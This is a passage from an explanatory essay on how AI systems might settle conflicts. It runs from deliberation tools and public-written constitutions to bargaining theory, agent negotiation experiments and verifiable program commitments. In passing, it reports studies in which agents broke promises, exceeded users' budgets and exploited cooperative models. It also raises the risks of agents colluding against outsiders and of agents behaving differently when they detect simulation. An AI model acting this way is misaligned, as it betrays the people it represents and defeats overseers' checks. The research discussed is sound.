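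These are strong results for helping people talk. They are weaker evidence about conflicts like the towns', because the participants were agreeing on a paragraph and none of them stood to lose water.

The machine also needs a voting rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example. If one option beats every other head to head, this method elects it, so it would pick plan X. The paper describes the rule as something designers can adjust, for instance to amplify minorities. An earlier version of the machine tried rules ranging from equal weight for everyone to counting only the most dissatisfied member. Those rules compare how strongly people feel, which rewards exaggeration. An adjustable voting rule is useful because everyone can see it, but the towns would have to agree on who can change it.

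Critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports one argument that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. It reports another that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what discussion is for. Some people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI, especially if they already distrusted AI.

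Taking part means reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops, and even willing participants have limited time. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes handing this work to AI representatives. That would save people effort, but it brings back the problem of single-principal alignment, since each representative has to be loyal to its own person.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults to write the rules for a chatbot. The sample was roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The team removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, leaving 275, and turned the most widely accepted ones into a "constitution",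 a list of principles for training a model.

To measure acceptance, the team used software to sort the participants into two groups by how they voted. It then estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two figures. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other, and 95% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 73% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285, so it fails to reach the cut-off of about 0.72. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. That seems too harsh, because either group could block a statement that the other strongly supported. But the rule protects only minorities large enough for the software to recognise as a group.

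Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The public's model showed less bias on nine social dimensions, such as age and race, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics and helpfulness. On contentious topics, where one might have expected it to refuse, it tended to reframe the matter positively. The team could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

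The experiment is also a fair test of the simple thesis. The team used the same training method for both constitutions, and it worked, so to some extent engineers can change the values and leave the rest alone. But the method also affected which of the public's wishes survived. The team dropped the statement that an AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. They also kept the public's constitution to 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's, partly because they thought their training method was more likely to succeed that way.

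The organisers made many other choices themselves and listed them openly. They chose American participants, screened out people who had never heard of generative AI after pilot runs with such people had produced poor data, and wrote 21 example statements to start the voting.

OpenAI has since done something similar worldwide. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with the document, and where they did not, it made some changes of its own choosing. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviewed an earlier OpenAI programme that paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part. It concluded that the teams shared several assumptions that they rarely stated, and suggested that other forms of participation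 might have to come from outside the technology industry.

### How companies rank the people their models serve

In everyday use, AI companies settle conflicts between principals by ranking them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic; operators, who build products with Claude; and users, who talk to those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but the order is not strict. For example, a bank can tell Claude to discuss only banking, but it cannot turn Claude against its customers' basic interests or make Claude deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

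OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar chain of command, in which the company's rules come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*, the aim is to give developers and users substantial control while keeping safety measures in place.

There is a good engineering reason to rank the people who instruct a model. Their instructions often conflict, and if the latest message always won, any user could cancel a safety rule by typing a sentence. But engineering does not require this particular order, which mostly follows who has a contract with whom. If Town A's water company used Claude to run the reservoir, the company would be the operator and Town A's residents might be users. Town B's residents would be neither, although they have as much to lose. Under Anthropic's constitution,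 Claude should consider the interests of people who are not its principals, but those people have no right to give it instructions.

The companies wrote these rankings themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as continually changing, partly in response to public feedback. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticise them, but a company can ignore the comments it invites. The argument that engineers lack the authority to choose other people's values is strongest here, and it applies equally to company boards.

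### Who counts, how much, and who hears complaints

Before the towns could use any of these methods, they would have to decide who is counted, and, as Baum argued, they cannot leave that choice to the machine. In *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) raises the same question about chatbots, whose developers must choose which people give feedback.

They would also have to set the weights. If every household counts equally, Town A wins any majority vote when its residents agree, but if each town counts equally, the towns tie. An engineer could help by working out who would have run short of water under each arrangement in the droughts of the past 50 years, so that both sides knew what they were agreeing to.

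American officials faced choices like these over the waiting list for kidney transplants. In the early 2000s, the system favoured patients who had waited longest and those likely to gain the most years of life. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it gave enough weight to medical urgency. A 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation led to a new algorithm that weighed ten factors. Tessler and colleagues report that doctors and patient groups widely praised it.

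Finally, people need somewhere to appeal. A household in Town B that loses its water should be able to find out how the controller counted its wishes, and to complain to someone who can change the result. In the Habermas Machine, the nearest thing to an appeal is the round of criticism, which goes back to the same machine. An engineer can keep the records an appeal would need, but the towns have to appoint the person who reads them and decide whether the water stays off during the appeal.

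## Can AI agents working for rival parties reach fair and efficient deals?

If the towns don't want to share a controller, each can keep its own AI agent and let the two agents negotiate. Either town can turn down a deal it dislikes, so nobody has to pick a voting rule that overrides one town's wishes. This makes bargaining look less political than voting, but how well a town does depends heavily on how it would manage without a deal, and the agents have little control over that.

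### Dividing four units

If both towns restrain their pumping, each gets 2 units of benefit. Suppose they can divide the total of 4 units however they like by transferring water or money. If the talks fail, both overdraw and get 1 unit each, which is their outside option (what a party gets without a deal). Every split from 3 and 1 to 1 and 3 leaves both towns at least as well off as no deal, so the agents can still disagree about which split to choose.

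In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing among such deals by four conditions:

- No other deal is better for one party and at least as good for the other.
- Parties in identical positions get the same.
- The units in which someone measures a party's benefit make no difference.
- If a deal that would not have won drops off the list, the choice stays the same.

Only one rule meets all four. If a and b are the benefits the towns get from a deal, and d(A) and d(B) are their outside options, the rule picks the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

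(a − d(A)) × (b − d(B))

If two agents are dividing a total of 4 and each would get 1 without a deal, the solution is 2 each, which maximizes the product of their gains at 1 × 1 = 1. A split of 2.5 and 1.5 gives only 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Now suppose Town A has a private well that would give it a benefit of 2 if the talks failed. There are still 4 units to share, but Town A will not accept less than 2 and Town B will not accept less than 1. That leaves 1 unit to bargain over. The Nash rule divides it equally, so Town A gets 2.5 and Town B gets 1.5. In general, Town A's share is 2 plus half the difference between its outside option and Town B's.

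Town A gets the extra half unit even if it never uses the well. It would therefore profit from spending 0.4 on a well it needs only for the negotiation, although the towns together would be 0.4 worse off. Town A would also get 2.5 if it could cut Town B's outside option from 1 to 0, say by threatening to block Town B's emergency pipeline. A skilful agent negotiating for Town A would notice both ways to gain.

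Whether 2.5 to 1.5 is fair depends on where the well came from. Town A's residents may have saved for years to dig it, or a colonial governor may have given their ancestors the only land with groundwater. The formula gives the same split in both cases. Both towns should prefer that split to no deal, but it reflects any advantage one town had before bargaining.

Economists have devised other rules, which can give different answers. Suppose there is no well, the towns trade only water, and Town B's narrow pipes limit its benefit to 2. Under the Nash rule the towns still get 2 each, because the limit only rules out deals that the rule would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule drops Nash's fourth condition and gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained over having no deal. Town A could have gained up to 2 and Town B only 1, so Town A gets about 2.33 and Town B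 about 1.67. An engineer can program either rule in an afternoon, but Town B has a good reason to prefer the Nash rule, which gives it more.

### What the agents keep to themselves

Both rules assume that everybody knows how much each party stands to gain. A negotiator usually has good reason to hide this, and hiding it can prevent deals that would have helped both sides.

Suppose Town A can sell Town B an extra share of this year's water. Each town knows what the share is worth to it. The other town knows only that the value lies somewhere between nothing and $1 million, with every figure equally likely. An ideal bargaining procedure would have four properties:

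1. The share changes hands whenever it is worth more to Town B than to Town A.
2. Each agent does best by being honest, provided the other is honest.
3. Neither town expects to lose by taking part.
4. Nobody outside the deal has to put in money.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure can produce a trade exactly when the buyer values the good more than the seller does, give both sides reason to report their values truthfully, leave neither side expecting to lose by taking part, and run without outside money. The theorem applies to one buyer and one seller whose private values are independent and could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges.

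The proof covers every possible bargaining procedure. Whatever procedure the agents use, a trusted broker could ask each agent for its true value and then make the moves that agent would have made. An agent would gain nothing by lying to the broker, because the broker already bargains for it as well as it would itself. So if no procedure with honest reporting can be fully efficient, no other procedure can be either.

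Even under a simple procedure, agents can miss deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose each agent writes down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if Town B's offer is at least as high as Town A's asking price. Town A's agent has a reason to ask for more than the water is worth to the town, and Town B's agent has a reason to offer less. In one equilibrium, Town A asks for two-thirds of its true value plus $250,000, and Town B offers two-thirds of its true value plus about $83,000. If the water is worth $400,000 to Town A and $600,000 to Town B, Town A asks for about $517,000 and Town B offers about $483,000. The towns don't trade, although both would have gained from a sale at $500,000.

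Under this procedure, the towns trade only if the water is worth at least $250,000 more to Town B. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no unsubsidised procedure produces a larger total gain in this example. The procedure misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the trades with the smallest gains, so the towns still get about 84% of the possible benefit. To make every worthwhile trade happen, an outsider would have to contribute about $167,000 each time the towns bargained, which is as much as the towns would gain from the trade on average.

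The loss can be larger if the towns have different expectations about each other. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best possible procedure always achieves at least half of the potential gain, and that in some cases it can do no better. Researchers had previously known only that the worst case lay between about 32% and 74%.

So a more intelligent agent cannot overcome the problem by bargaining better, but a different kind of market might help. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a method for markets with many buyers and sellers. An organiser works out which trades are worthwhile, cancels the least valuable one if necessary, and uses the cancelled pair's bids to set prices for everyone else. Every trader then does best by bidding honestly. Losing one marginal deal hardly matters when hundreds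 of farmers are trading water, but if only two towns are trading, the cancelled deal would be the only one.

### Paying the neighbour

Even after the agents agree to share the water, each town still gains by overdrawing. A water authority could fine them, as a regulator would, but the towns can also write the penalty into their own contract. Suppose they agree that a town that overdraws alone must pay the other 1.5 units. The payoffs, with Town A's first, become:

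| | Town B restrains | Town B overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Town A restrains** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **Town A overdraws** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If Town B restrains, Town A now gets 2 by restraining and 1.5 by overdrawing. If Town B overdraws, Town A gets 1.5 by restraining, all of it compensation, and 1 by overdrawing. Restraint is better in both cases. Any payment t above 1 has this effect. A town that overdraws alone gets 3 − t, which is less than the 2 it would get by restraining. A town that restrains alone gets t, which is more than the 1 it would get by overdrawing.

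The payment moves money between the towns, so it costs them nothing overall, and neither pays it if both show restraint. The towns can also agree that one will pay the other a fixed sum every year. This would give them an unequal split, such as the one the well led to, without weakening either town's reason to show restraint.

### Six models in four dilemmas

AI agents might fail to find such a contract, or reject it, even if it would help them all. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CoopEval* with six language models from 2024 and 2025, counting one twice because it ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had it play with all the others in four social dilemmas.

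The first was a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the reservoir. In the second, three players could pay into a common fund, which grew by half and was then split equally among all three, whether or not they had paid. The third was a price war in which two sellers each gained by undercutting the other. In the fourth, one player decided whether to invest money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the proceeds.

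Tewolde and colleagues converted the results to a scale on which 0 is the payoff if everyone defects (acts selfishly) and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. With nothing added to the games, the average was 0.07. The newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated in about half of its decisions in most games, and the others took advantage of it.

The researchers then added one of four mechanisms. Each left the players free to make their original moves and brought in no points from outside.

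The simplest was repetition, in which the same players met again and could see what each had done in the last three rounds. After every round, there was an 80% chance of another. In the reservoir example, that is more than enough to make restraint the better choice if each town responds to overdrawing by overdrawing in every later round. A town that always restrains can then expect five rounds at 2 units, or 10 in total. A town that overdraws from the start gets 3 units once and can then expect four rounds at 1, or 7 in total.

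With reputation, each player met a new partner every round but could see that partner's recent history. In one version, players could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, which should help them tell a bully from a player who was punishing one.

A mediator is a third party to which players can hand over their decision, knowing in advance what it plans to do. For the towns, the mediator could hold back for both if both hand over control, and overdraw for a town that hands over control alone. A town that hands over control then doesn't risk being the only one to hold back. Handing over control is never worse for a town than overdrawing, and it is better if the other town also hands over control.

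Contracts set payments that depended on what each player did, like the towns' penalty clause. For both mediators and contracts, every model drafted a proposal and the group voted on which to use, but players could still refuse the winning proposal.

| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Reputation** | 0.23 to 0.32 | Not tested |
| **Repetition** | 0.59 | 0.99 |
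| **Mediators** | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each of these mechanisms can support either full cooperation or universal defection among selfish players, so the large differences reflect how well the models used each one. They used reputation badly. They cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record, and the version with more information about past partners produced the lower score, 0.23. Contracts required much less insight because a single model could draft a good one, the others only had to recognise it, and the best move was usually obvious once they had accepted it.

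The last column of the table comes from a simulation of competition. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model and then, over 1,000 steps, increased the share of those that earned more, as if users were switching to whichever agent served them best. Without a mechanism, selection drove out the more cooperative models, and almost all the agents defected. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection drove out the models that defected or failed to use the mechanism properly.

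This is encouraging because competition in these games favored cooperation once the rules made cooperating advantageous. Critch's account of automated firms using up the world's resources depended on competition rewarding the most ruthless. However, the simulation assumes that users can tell which agent serves them best.

Cooperation sometimes led to unequal shares. Under contracts, the Gemini model without step-by-step reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude averaged 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous.

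The software running the game also made every contract payment, so no model could accept a contract and then refuse to pay. The mediator always followed its published plan. Repetition needs neither guarantee, so the rise from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition may be the most useful result for rivals with no court to enforce their agreements.

### Contracts in code and in plain language

The contracts in *CoopEval* each covered a single move. Many real deals require one side to do its part first and wait for its reward, which lets the other side take the benefit without giving anything in return. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces a board game called CT-Bench to study this problem.

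Two agents, Red and Blue, start in one corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the opposite corner. Most squares are red or blue, and an agent has to give up a chip of the matching colour to enter one of these squares. Each agent starts with 14 chips, all of its own colour. An agent that finishes scores 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

The agents could make non-binding promises to pay for each other's later steps. Averaged over six models, they broke 32% of these promises, though one model broke 1% and another broke 94%.

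Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game began. In the code-like version, another model turned their agreement into a structured list of which player would pay for which square. Once both agents accepted the list, the software made the payments, and a player that could not pay lost all its points. In the natural-language version, the agents' conversation was the contract, and a judge model read it at each turn to decide whether it covered the move.

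Code-like contracts raised the players' joint reward from 0.77 to 0.89 of the maximum, averaged over all the boards. Code-like and natural-language contracts differed most clearly on boards where each agent needed the other's chips. On those boards, both agents finished in 79% of games with a code-like contract, 61% with no contract, and 46% with a natural-language contract.

The judge made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors are unlikely to explain the difference between the two versions. The contracts were about equally good, covering roughly 2.6 squares per game in both. The agents needed four between them, so they still had to make further trades during play. They agreed on 1.4 of these per game with a code-like contract, but only 0.7 with a natural-language one. When agents with a natural-language contract refused to trade, they cited the contract in their reasoning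 94% of the time, as if it already covered everything they needed.

On other boards, Red could finish alone but Blue could not. Code-like contracts raised Blue's average reward by 68%, while Red had no statistically significant gain. This probably reflects poor bargaining by Red rather than generosity. A contract could have opened shorter routes for Red as well, but Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models often failed to see them and settled for an even exchange. In 49% of these contracts, each player paid for the same number of squares. Only 6% of these unequal boards ended with both players doing better than they could have done alone.

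A third type of contract let the agents promise each other points for finishing. On the unequal boards these deals were often lopsided, and in 39% of cases only one player was promised any points. Red also got better terms when it knew how much Blue depended on it. In a test with GPT-4.1, Red negotiated a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and 5.1 when they could not. Keeping information private can therefore protect the weaker party, although it also causes some good deals to fail. If a water authority made both towns publish their reserves, they might agree sooner, but on worse terms for Town B.

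Every model in the study played only against copies of itself, usually once per board, and none was among the strongest available at the time. Stronger models would probably find more of the deals that benefit both sides, but they might also be better at exploiting a partner with no alternative.

### Agents trading for people

In a real market, the two sides will often have different agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment from December 2025 in which Claude models traded for 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person for less than 10 minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person's agent then got a budget of $100 and haggled in the company's messaging system without checking back with that person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for the same snowboard the buyer already owned, and the employees handed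 over the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets in which the goods did not change hands. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another market.

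People hardly noticed when Haiku got them worse deals. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. This weakens the case for relying on competition to improve agents, because people who cannot tell that they are getting worse deals have little reason to switch. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices. However, the participants were colleagues who had volunteered, and the market was not especially competitive.

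Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in a simulated consumer market. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, nine models bought and sold 50 products drawn at random from electronic devices, motor vehicles and real estate. Stronger models tended to get better prices as both buyers and sellers, and the seller's model made more difference than the buyer's. Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets or sold below cost.

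*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between agents for a buyer and a supplier, in which only the buyer knew the demand for the product. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. This doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, which applies when both sides have private information. But the agents took about three rounds on average, when an ideal pair would have needed 1.25. If waiting was costly, the delay used up 21% to 34% of the possible profit.

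The division of the profit depended on more than capability. Within one company's range of models, the stronger one usually got more. This pattern did not hold between companies, and Alibaba's best Qwen model kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to other companies' leading models. How patient each agent was instructed to be had the largest effect. A firm can change that instruction without buying a better model, so giving everyone access to the same AI would not guarantee equal deals.

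Capability mattered more for avoiding outright mistakes. The weakest group of models accepted deals in which one side lost money in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. An engineer can largely prevent such losses with a program that checks the figures before an agent signs. Someone would have to define unfairness before an engineer could write a similar check for it.

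Agents can also bargain differently from people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o earned about as much as people did, but they tended to make concessions that the other side was likely to accept, while the people cared more about a fair exchange. An opponent that recognised the agents' habit could exploit it.

The design of the marketplace also affects results. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated customers' agents choosing between businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal outcome, but only when the search system worked perfectly. All of them strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a quick response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. Whoever runs such a market could change the results without altering anyone's agent, for instance by holding all offers until a deadline.

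### Before and after the deal

Somebody has to decide what each town owns before their agents can trade it, and this decision affects efficiency as well as fairness. If Town A owns the whole reservoir, the towns are a seller and a buyer, and private information may prevent deals that would benefit both. Joint ownership makes efficient deals easier to reach. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer (1987) proved in *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* that partners can divide an asset efficiently despite private information, provided that no single partner owns too large a share. This is roughly because a partner who might end up either buying or selling has less to gain from overstating or understating the asset's value.

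They applied the idea to a US Federal Aviation Administration proposal to hand out landing slots at busy airports by lottery. They suggested giving each airline a share of a slot equal to its chance of winning it, then letting the airlines bid for the whole slot. Similarly, if a legislature gave the two towns equal shares in the reservoir, that might make possible an efficient bargain that exclusive ownership would not. Economists can work out which starting shares allow this, but they have no authority to change Town A's ownership of the reservoir.

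Agents are unequal partly because some parties can afford better ones. A water authority could lend Town B an agent as good as Town A's, much as courts appoint lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one. It would also have to check how each town had configured its agent, because the patience setting mattered so much in Liang and Xu's experiments. But a better agent would not make up for Town B's lack of a well. The Nash split assumes that both towns bargain perfectly, and Town A still gets 2.5.

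The towns also need something to replace the game software that made every payment in the experiments. Each might deposit 1.5 units' worth of money with a bank at the start of the year. If a meter showed that only one town had overdrawn, the bank could pay the other. Engineers can automate these payments as long as both towns have reason to trust the meter, but someone still has to decide whether a burst pipe counts as overdrawing. If Town B cannot afford the deposit, Town A won't believe its promise, even if Town B is sincere.

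Finally, an efficient deal between the towns may be bad for everyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the mechanisms they tested could also help agents collude at other people's expense. For example, the two towns could protect their reservoir by diverting the river that feeds the farms downstream. Both towns would gain at the expense of farmers who had no agent in the negotiation. A court could refuse to enforce such a contract, but an automatic payment system would keep enforcing it unless somebody had the authority and the technical means to switch it off.

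## Can commitments made through AI systems be verified?

Two towns in the same country can each leave a deposit with a bank, and a court can make the bank pay out. Rival states have no court above them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why such states ever fight. Both sides suffer losses in a war, so there should almost always be a settlement that both prefer, such as dividing the disputed land roughly as a war would have, without the losses from fighting.

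### Why rational parties fight

Fearon found two main reasons why sensible leaders might still fail to settle. The first is private information. Leaders know things about their own strength that their rivals don't, and they have a reason to bluff. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and Japan would have made winning harder by explaining how it planned to win.

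The other reason is a commitment problem, which arises when both sides know of a deal they prefer to war, but at least one would have a reason to break it. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1 to each. A state has a 70% chance of winning if it attacks first, 30% if its rival does, and 50% if they attack together. Each state loses 0.1 by fighting, whether or not it wins. An even split gives each state 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it could expect if both attacked together. But a surprise attack is worth 0.7 minus 0.1, or 0.6. Each state would need 0.6 of the territory to have no reason to attack, and there is only 1 to share. If each state lost 0.25 by fighting, a surprise attack would be worth 0.45 and the even split would hold.

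Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first was often large enough to rule out every deal, and thought it more often narrows the range of deals that would last. When the advantage is decisive, though, repetition doesn't help, because a destroyed state can't retaliate later. Fearon also considered disputes over things that can't be divided, such as a throne, but found them a less convincing explanation for war. Powell (2006) later argued that these disputes are commitment problems too.

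AI might ease the information problem, because software can reveal one fact and keep the rest secret. For example, Town A could use a program that discloses how much water the town has stored only if Town B's program does the same. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* studies programs of this kind. Commitment is harder, since being cleverer doesn't make an agent's promises more binding. But software makes it possible to write a promise that the other side can read and check.

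AI could also make both problems worse. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that the two problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state gets close to building superintelligent AI, and that the commitment problem is the more serious. A state about to become far more powerful can promise to treat its rivals well, but they may have no way to hold it to the promise afterwards.

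### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, worked out what happens if each player in a game submits a program, and each program can read the others before it acts. In the reservoir example, each town could submit this one:

*Restrain if the other program is identical to mine. Otherwise, overdraw.*

If both towns submit this program, the texts match, both restrain, and each town gets 2. If Town A submits any other program, the texts no longer match, so Town B's program overdraws. Town A then gets 1 if its new program overdraws and 0 if it restrains, both less than 2. The same is true for Town B, so neither town gains by switching, even in a single round with no fine or judge.

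Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support a wide range of outcomes in any game, provided that each player gets at least what it could secure whatever the others did. In the reservoir example, each town can always secure 1. The shared program could have Town A overdraw a quarter of the time while Town B always restrains. Town A would then average 2.25 and Town B 1.5. Town B still would not switch programs, because it would get at most 1 if it did. Two programs that always overdraw are also in equilibrium, so the towns still have to bargain over which program to submit.

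The identical-program rule is also fragile. If one engineer names a variable "water" and the other names it "flow", the texts differ and both towns overdraw, even though the programs are otherwise identical.

### Programs that don't have to match

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that try to prove things about each other. One program searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

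Two of these programs will cooperate with each other, provided that they can search for long enough proofs. This outcome is hard to predict because each program's choice depends on finding a proof about the other. When the researchers asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect.

The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system of logic can prove that "a proof of P would make P true", then it can prove P. Here, P is the statement that both towns show restraint. If a short enough proof of P existed, both programs would find it and show restraint, so such a proof would make P true. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that such a proof exists, so both programs find it and show restraint.

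The same logic can also produce a bad result. Two copies of a program that restrains itself unless it can prove that the other will overdraw will both overdraw, even though this policy sounds friendlier. Critch and his co-authors concluded that organisations about to open their inner workings to each other should first check which of these two policies they follow.

If its logic is sound, a program that cooperates only after proving that the other program will cooperate never restrains itself while the other overdraws. It also cooperates with many programs whose code is very different from its own. But it won't cooperate with a program whose code is too tangled for it to find a proof, even if that program would have cooperated.

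Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, but the search is very quick if someone supplies the right proof at the start. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers have since expressed this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and automated the writing of cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

Another approach is for each program to simulate the other, but each could then simulate the other simulating it, without end. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoided this with a program that has a small chance of cooperating immediately and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If the chance is 5%, a chain of simulations averages 20 levels before it stops. Two such programs always cooperate, because the last one in the chain cooperates and the rest copy it. A town that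 always overdrew against this program would average 1.1 units (3 units 5% of the time and 1 unit the rest), well below 2.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that simulation-based programs respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically, so variable names no longer matter.

Verifying commitments has been harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma after receiving each other's code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. A later tournament gave every entrant a ready-made way to simulate opponents. Language models can now write such programs, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that their programs parsed the opponent's code and adapted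 to it.

### A less harmful version of the same fight

Agents may sometimes fight regardless of what their principals want. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed that the principals could at least make the fight less destructive, without having to agree on who should win.

Suppose that in a drought the agents of two towns can each insist on extra water or yield. If both yield, each town gets 2. If only one insists, its town gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both insist, they cut each other's pipelines and each town gets −4. One equilibrium is for each agent to insist a sixth of the time, which gives each town an average of about 1.83.

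The towns could tell their agents to file lawsuits instead of cutting pipelines, so that a clash leaves each town with 0. With this instruction alone, the average falls to 1.5, because clashes are less harmful and the agents insist half the time in the corresponding equilibrium. The towns therefore also need to tell their agents to treat a lawsuit as if it were as bad as a severed pipeline when deciding whether to insist. The agents then insist as often as they did before lawsuits replaced pipeline cutting, but the clashes do less damage, and the average rises to about 1.94.

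This is a "safe" Pareto improvement because neither town has to predict how the agents would have handled the original conflict. However they would have played, neither town does worse under the new instructions, and both do better whenever there is a clash. By contrast, *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers whether to let two people play Chicken or give them $5 each. The better choice depends on how the game would have gone.

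The towns could get a similar benefit from "renegotiation", described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). The towns' programs would first work out what they would normally do. If the result was wasteful, they would switch to an outcome better for both towns.

Each town has to trust that the other gave its agent the agreed instructions. Suppose Town A secretly leaves out the second instruction. Its agent then acts on the fact that a clash now does little harm, while Town B's agent still behaves as if a clash meant a severed pipeline. Town A's agent can insist every time and average 2.5, while Town B gets only about 0.83. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) looks for improvements that rely only on commitments people can check afterwards. This is more realistic than requiring full openness, but it still needs a reliable record of what each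 agent did.

### What one town can prove to the other

All these results assume that a program's text determines what its owner will do. For present AI systems, the assumption fails in three places.

The most basic difficulty is that nobody can read a neural network like ordinary code, because its behaviour depends on its weights, the huge set of numbers that training produces. Even if Town A handed over every weight and Town B's engineers ran the model, they could not work out what it would do in every possible drought. A program looking for a proof of cooperation would probably find none, so it would overdraw. Simulation is more promising, but it covers only the situations that somebody thinks to try, and it fails if the agent can recognise a simulation and behaves differently in one. Town A may also refuse to share the weights, because anybody who can run its agent can find out the worst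 deal it would accept.

Engineers can avoid some of this by enforcing the commitment outside the network. The network could do the bargaining, while a short conventional program between it and the pumps blocks any pumping above the agreed quota. Proving how a short program will behave is much easier. This works for a promise such as "never pump more than a million litres a day", but not for "negotiate in good faith", which nobody can reduce to a few lines of code.

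Even if Town B accepts the model it has seen, Town A may run a different one, a problem that Reuel and colleagues considered open in 2024. Similarly, users usually can't tell whether a middleman has substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a newer system in which a provider first commits to a particular model and can then attach to each response a proof that this model produced it. The proof uses a zkSNARK, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.

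Attested hardware, such as the secure enclaves that can certify an audited model, offers similar assurance, but Town B has to trust the chip and its maker. That may be reasonable for two towns that buy from the same manufacturer. It is much less reasonable for rival states if one suspects that the other helped design the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes checking data at the link between a whole data centre and the outside world, to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust.

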